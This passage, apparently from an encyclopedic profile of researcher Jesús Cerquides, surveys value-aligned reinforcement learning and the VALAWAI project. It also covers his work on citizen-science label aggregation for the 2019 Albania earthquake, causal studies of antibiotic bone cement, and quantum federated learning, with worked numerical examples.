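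Manel Rodríguez-Soto, Rodríguez-Aguilar and others build the values into the rewards from which an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The multi-objective version gives a separate reward for each objective. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains an earlier method by Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines the agent's own reward with an ethical one. The method gives the ethical reward the smallest weight that guarantees every optimal policy is as ethical as possible.

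In the earlier illustration, the agent gained 10 by breaking the norm and 3 by obeying. If obeying also earns one unit of ethical reward, that unit must be worth more than 7 for obeying to be the better choice. This works even if nobody catches the agent breaking the norm, but it is guaranteed only for agents that train with the modified rewards and learn the best policy.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to several values at once. The researchers demonstrated it on a simulated autonomous vehicle, using the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle learnt different behaviour depending on how they ranked the values. Cerquides is not one of the paper's eight authors.

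### Can values share a scale?

A single alignment score requires an exchange rate between values, such as two points for civility to one for timeliness. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned with, cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental values are often incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Any ranking of them is then a contested choice. The paper makes this point about regulations, but it applies even more directly to a program that assigns numbers to the ranking.

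One reply is to keep the scores for each value separate. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends multi-objective learning because it makes trade-offs explicit. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir developed a way to do this for an organisation's protocols, using firefighting as the example. Their program finds every Pareto-optimal protocol, meaning one that no alternative improves on for one value without doing worse on another. If three protocols score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, the first is excluded because the second scores higher on both, and the organisation chooses between the other two.

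This removes the need for an exchange rate, but it may not narrow the choice much. In the litter example, all three norms are Pareto-optimal, so the people in charge would still have to choose among all three, though they would know what they would give up with each. Someone must also still put a number on how far each action promotes each value, and people may disagree about that as much as about the ranking.

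### Value-aware AI and the VALAWAI project

Nardine Osman of IIIA-CSIC is working on a way to obtain those numbers. With Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, Osman's group is collecting cases that record a patient's condition, a treatment and the condition afterwards. Doctors will mark whether each treatment promotes or demotes four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. An evolutionary algorithm will then search for the formulas that best match the doctors' answers.

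The hospital work is part of a wider programme on value-aware AI. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines this as AI that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Osman counts Montes and Sierra's work as research on abiding by values, and describes research on explanation as underdeveloped.

The largest project in the programme is VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), which was due to run from October 2022 to September 2026. The European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of €3,926,432, with CSIC as coordinator and Sierra as the contact. Osman is a lead scientist in VALAWAI and also mentions leading a Spanish-funded project on value engineering (Osman, 2024). VALAWAI and the Spanish-funded Value Awareness Engineering project (VAE) both supported the work in Osman's 2025 paper.

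VALAWAI is meant to moderate social media, keep social robots within ethical norms, and help with medical decisions. Its software design is inspired by the global neuronal workspace, a theory that explains consciousness as the sharing of information across the brain. According to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the goal is to develop a component that does the same job as human moral consciousness.

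The results up to March 2025 were much more modest. According to CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the partners had defined the architecture, proposed a design for the software toolbox and chosen ways to measure value awareness. They had found that the moral values people express on social media help distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely. They had also enabled a talking robot to respond to what it sees, and reported on six interactions with it. They had begun collecting data and holding focus groups for all three uses, but were still setting up experiments on the harm that existing AI does. According to the EIC, the work remaining in 2026, as the project neared its final phase, included consolidating the open-source toolbox and testing value-aware AI in real-world settings.

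Two of Cerquides's co-authors from 2016 went on to work on values. Ossowski co-wrote a 2023 paper on value-aware agents, which *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites. IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics* lists several recent papers by Noriega but none by Cerquides for 2025 or 2026. Cerquides has no known paper on human values and no known role in VALAWAI or VAE. His clearest link to the programme is that *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, the journal version of Montes and Sierra's tax study, cites the 2016 paper by Fagundes and colleagues.

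## Citizen science, medicine and safety since 2020

In May 2020, Cerquides became principal investigator for CSIC's part of Crowd4SDG, a European project on citizen science. In citizen science, volunteers from the public collect or label data, and sometimes help run the project. The six partners, including the University of Geneva and the physics laboratory CERN, studied how volunteers could help measure progress towards the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, especially the one on climate. According to CSIC's *Crowd4SDG, artificial intelligence to democratise decision making in citizen science*, the partners planned to set new climate challenges every year and invite teams to work on them in four stages: gather, evaluate, accelerate and refine. IIIA-CSIC was to propose algorithms for unconventional data, such as social media posts, and tools to make citizen science more democratic.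 The project ended in 2023.

Cerquides said that in some of these projects a few people at the top make the decisions. He proposed adapting tools such as Decidim, a platform that town councils use to involve residents in their decisions, so that volunteers could share in running projects. In his view, AI can provide "tools that help citizens reach consensus and consolidate a common position". IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2023* lists two papers he wrote with Bjoern Komander and others, one about tools for analysing and improving online discussions and the other about finding experts for citizen science.

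*A Conceptual Probabilistic Framework for Annotation Aggregation of Citizen Science Data* (Cerquides, Mülâyim and colleagues, 2021) deals with a more limited kind of participation, in which volunteers only interpret data. It also uses the word "consensus", but for a set of probabilities that a program calculates from people's answers, without anyone having to discuss anything or change their mind. This kind of consensus assumes that each question has a right answer, which is reasonable for a photograph of a damaged building but less so for a decision about what a project should study.

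### Estimating the right labels and the errors together

Volunteers make mistakes, so projects usually show each item to several people. Annotation aggregation combines their labels into a single estimate of the correct label. The usual method is majority voting, which gives every vote the same weight.

As an illustration, take three people who look at a photograph of a building. One of them, who is right 90% of the time, says "damage". The other two, who are right 60% of the time, say "none". If damage and no damage were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule compares how probable these three answers are in each case:

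- if there is damage: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if there is none: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of damage is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority reported no damage. If damage were rarer, appearing in only one photograph in ten, the same answers would give a probability of about 0.31.

Nobody knows in advance how accurate each person is, and the project has no correct answers to check them against. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without those answers, and Cerquides and colleagues built on it.

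When there are more than two labels, a single accuracy figure is not enough, because people confuse some labels more often than others. The model uses an error matrix π, where π(i, j) is the probability that a person gives label j to an item whose true label is i. A perfect annotator would have ones on the diagonal of this matrix and zeros everywhere else. Another set of numbers, τ, gives the share of items that have each true label. The probability that an item's true label is i is then proportional to

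τ(i) × π(i, first label given) × π(i, second label given) × …

A program can estimate π, τ and the true labels together with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. It starts from the share of votes. An image that two people call "severe" and one calls "moderate" counts at first as two-thirds severe and one-third moderate.
2. It estimates τ and π from these fractions as if they were ordinary counts. The same image adds 2/3 to the number of times that people called a severe image "moderate", and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to the number of times that they called a moderate image "severe".
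3. It recalculates the probabilities for every image from the new τ and π, then goes back to step 2. It stops when the probabilities settle.

To illustrate one round with invented numbers, suppose the program has estimated that 60% of images are severe and 5% are moderate. It has also estimated that people call severe images "severe" 80% of the time and "moderate" 10% of the time, and call moderate images "severe" 30% of the time and "moderate" 40% of the time. For the image above, step 3 compares 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0384 for severe with 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0018 for moderate. If the other labels are ruled out, the probability that the image is severe rises from 67% to 96%.

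In Dawid and Skene's model, each annotator has a separate error matrix, so one careful annotator can outweigh two careless ones. A simpler version, the multinomial model, has one matrix for a whole group. Cerquides and colleagues set out a general framework that includes both models as special cases. It also lets labels depend on other characteristics of the annotator, the item and the subject area, such as how blurred a photograph is. Their case study used the multinomial model, so they compared groups and did not give individuals different weights.

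### The 2019 earthquake in Albania

The case study used Twitter images of the earthquake that struck Albania on 26 November 2019, the country's strongest in more than 40 years. An automatic system collected 9,241 tweets over four days and classed 907 images from them as relevant. Groups of volunteers, experts and paid workers then labelled every image as irrelevant or as showing no, minimal, moderate or severe damage. The volunteers and experts worked on a crowdsourcing platform for emergencies, and the paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

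| Group | People | Labels per image | Moderate damage labelled correctly | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 3 | 40% | Calling moderate damage severe (28%) |
| Volunteers | 50 | 3.3 | 13% | Calling moderate damage severe (44%) or irrelevant (37%) |
| Paid workers | 171 | 10 | Close to the experts | Calling irrelevant images severe (33%) |

The experts' labels were meant to be the right answers, but the experts were unanimous on only 61% of the images. Their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a common rule of thumb counts 0.81 or more as "almost perfect". Cerquides and colleagues therefore ran the EM algorithm on the experts' labels and used the resulting consensus as the truth when estimating the other groups' errors.

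All three groups were better at recognising severe damage than the intermediate levels. The experts had less than a 50% chance of correctly labelling an image with no, minimal or moderate damage. The volunteers' chance was near zero for images with no or minimal damage, because they usually labelled them irrelevant. Some of this may reflect different interpretations of "irrelevant", since a photograph of an intact building is arguably irrelevant to a survey of damage.

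These figures also come from few images. By the experts' consensus, 57% of the images showed severe damage and 34% were irrelevant. That leaves about 25 images with no damage and 20 with minimal damage, which received roughly 80 and 65 volunteer labels respectively. The experts were unreliable on these images, so a volunteer who disagreed with their consensus was not necessarily wrong.

Cerquides and colleagues next asked how many labels per image each group would need. They generated artificial sets of 1,000 and 10,000 images with the estimated τ, simulated labels with each group's estimated error matrix, and compared the model's answers with those from majority voting. With three labels per image, the two methods did about equally well for experts and volunteers. With more labels, the model was more accurate for every group. It kept improving as labels were added, whereas majority voting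 eventually stopped improving. The gap was especially clear for the paid workers.

Extra votes can stop helping when volunteers often mislabel a kind of image. Volunteers label images of moderate damage as severe 44% of the time, irrelevant 37% and moderate only 13%, so "severe" becomes more likely to win as more of them vote. The model can still identify the damage as moderate if no other kind of image typically produces the same split.

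Cerquides and colleagues concluded that their model needs fewer annotators than majority voting to reach the same accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the real volunteers gave about three labels per image, and the model had no clear advantage at that number. The simulation also favours the model because the model generated the artificial labels. The simulated annotators therefore make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, as the multinomial model assumes.

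People who look at the same photograph may not make mistakes independently. A building that was half demolished before the earthquake could mislead all of them. If three people who are each right 70% of the time say "damage", and the starting odds are even, the model gives damage a probability of 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93. But if they always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels add no information and the probability is only 0.7. Shared mistakes among the experts would be worse, because the model would rate the experts as accurate when they agree and count volunteers who labelled the building correctly as wrong.

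Cerquides and colleagues acknowledged that this independence assumption is strong and that other researchers had criticised it. Their general framework could reduce the problem by accounting for features that mislead people, but the version they applied to Albania didn't include any.

The EM algorithm can also converge to a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best overall. This happened with the simulated volunteers, whose error matrix has very low values on the diagonal for three of the five labels. On the set of 1,000 images, their average accuracy rose with more labels, but the results became less consistent.

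The method chooses the error rates that fit the data best. Cerquides's thesis avoided a similar shortcut by averaging over trees. He and his colleagues had started to experiment with Bayesian methods here too, but ran into a problem called label switching. With two labels, annotators who are right 90% of the time produce the same data as annotators who are wrong 90% of the time if the true labels are swapped. A program that considers every possibility needs extra information to distinguish these cases. The researchers also planned to have software choose which person should see which item, to reduce the number of labels a project needs.

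### Medical studies

Cerquides has also worked on several medical questions, including whether antibiotics in bone cement make artificial knees last longer. Surgeons use the cement to fix the implant in place, and the antibiotic is meant to prevent infection. Gil-Gonzalez, Velasco-Regúlez and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic-loaded bone cement is associated with a reduction of the risk*, studied knee replacements in the Catalan Arthroplasty Register from 2011 to 2020 and followed them until the end of 2023. Patients who had the antibiotic cement were less likely to need another operation on the implant. Cerquides was the third of six authors.

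Surgeons may choose the cement for particular kinds of patient, so the association does not prove that the cement caused the difference. The invented numbers below show how misleading a simple comparison can be.

| Patients | Antibiotic cement: failures | Plain cement: failures |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 64 of 800 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Low risk | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| All | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |

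The antibiotic cement does better in both groups but looks worse overall, because most of the patients who received it were at high risk. Causal inference is a set of methods for correcting such comparisons. One way is to estimate the failure rate if all 2,000 patients had received the same cement. Half of them are at high risk, so the rate would be (8 + 2)/2 = 5% with antibiotic cement and (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5% with plain cement.

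Velasco-Regulez, Gil-Gonzalez and Cerquides (2025) applied causal methods to the question in *The first causal inference analysis of the Catalan Arthroplasty Register* and again found that antibiotic cement helps knee prostheses last longer. This is better evidence than the association alone, but such methods can correct only for differences that the data capture. If surgeons chose the cement because of something the register does not record, the estimate could still be wrong.

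*Hydranet*, an earlier paper on method by Velasco-Regulez and Cerquides (2023), presented a neural network that estimates the effects of treatments with more than two options, such as several doses of a drug. Most such networks could compare only two options.

*Personalizing the first dose of FSH for IVF/ICSI patients through machine learning* (Correa, Cerquides and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a randomised trial in several fertility clinics. FSH is a hormone that stimulates the ovaries before doctors collect eggs. Too little yields few eggs, and too much can cause a dangerous overreaction. The trial is designed to test whether first doses chosen with machine learning give results that are not appreciably worse than those of current practice. Chance decides which patients get which treatment, which avoids the problem of unrecorded differences between the groups.

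### Learning from scattered quantum data

His recent work on quantum machine learning returns to the problem of combining imperfect sources. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each trains the model on its own data and sends only the adjusted parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. *Quantum Federated Learning for Noisy and Imbalanced State Discrimination* (January 2026), by Ballester, Blum and colleagues, applies this method to state discrimination, a basic problem in quantum physics. Cerquides is the third of its four authors.

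A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information, and the task is to tell which of two known states it is in. When the states overlap, no measurement can be right every time. For the pair in this experiment, with both states equally likely, the best possible measurement is right about 85% of the time. It requires rotating the qubit by 45 degrees, an angle the participants had to learn from labelled examples.

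Ballester and colleagues gave each of ten participants 100 examples, often with far more of one state than the other. A participant that sees mostly one state learns an angle that favours that state. The server averaged the angles after every five measurements, 20 times in all. If one participant learns an angle of 30 degrees and another learns 60, the average is the correct 45. The shared model came close to the best possible measurement, even when the researchers added noise to the qubits.

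This works only because the participants' biases cancel out, as the researchers noted. They drew the imbalances from a distribution centred on the true proportions. If most participants had too many examples of the same state, the average would be biased too, much as errors shared by annotators distort the labelling model's results. The researchers deliberately kept the experiment tiny, with one qubit and one adjustable angle, so that they could check the result against the known answer. An ordinary computer can easily simulate a system of that size, so the result does not show that quantum hardware makes learning faster.

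### Safety and his present post

Cerquides also co-wrote *Artificial intelligence for safety-critical systems in industrial and transportation domains*, a 2023 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Safety-critical systems are those whose failure could injure or kill people. He is fifth of the ten authors in IIIA-CSIC's 2023 publication list, and Jon Perez-Cerrolaza is first. The institute's 2024 publication list mistakenly lists four other people as its authors.

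He is a Scientific Researcher, the middle of the institute's three ranks for permanent researchers, above tenured scientist and below research professor. He headed the Learning Systems department in 2023, and IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024* lists him in the same post. The department develops machine-learning methods and applies them in areas such as health care, music and robotics. López de Mántaras, who supervised Cerquides's doctorate, is an honorary member.

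The 2024 report lists eight projects for the department, and Cerquides is principal investigator on seven. Two concern federated learning, one of which also involves quantum computing. Others deal with indoor air pollution, biodiversity and a wearable device for recording brain activity. A network on egg-cell biology trains 15 researchers, whose subjects range from preserving the fertility of cancer patients to saving the northern white rhinoceros.

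The seventh is HumanE-AI-Net, a European network that ran from 2020 to 2024 and helped fund the 2021 paper on annotation. Its aims included trustworthy AI that enhances human abilities and respects European values. His colleague Enric Plaza led the department's only project specifically on the ethics of AI, which produced training materials and did preparatory work for an observatory of AI use.
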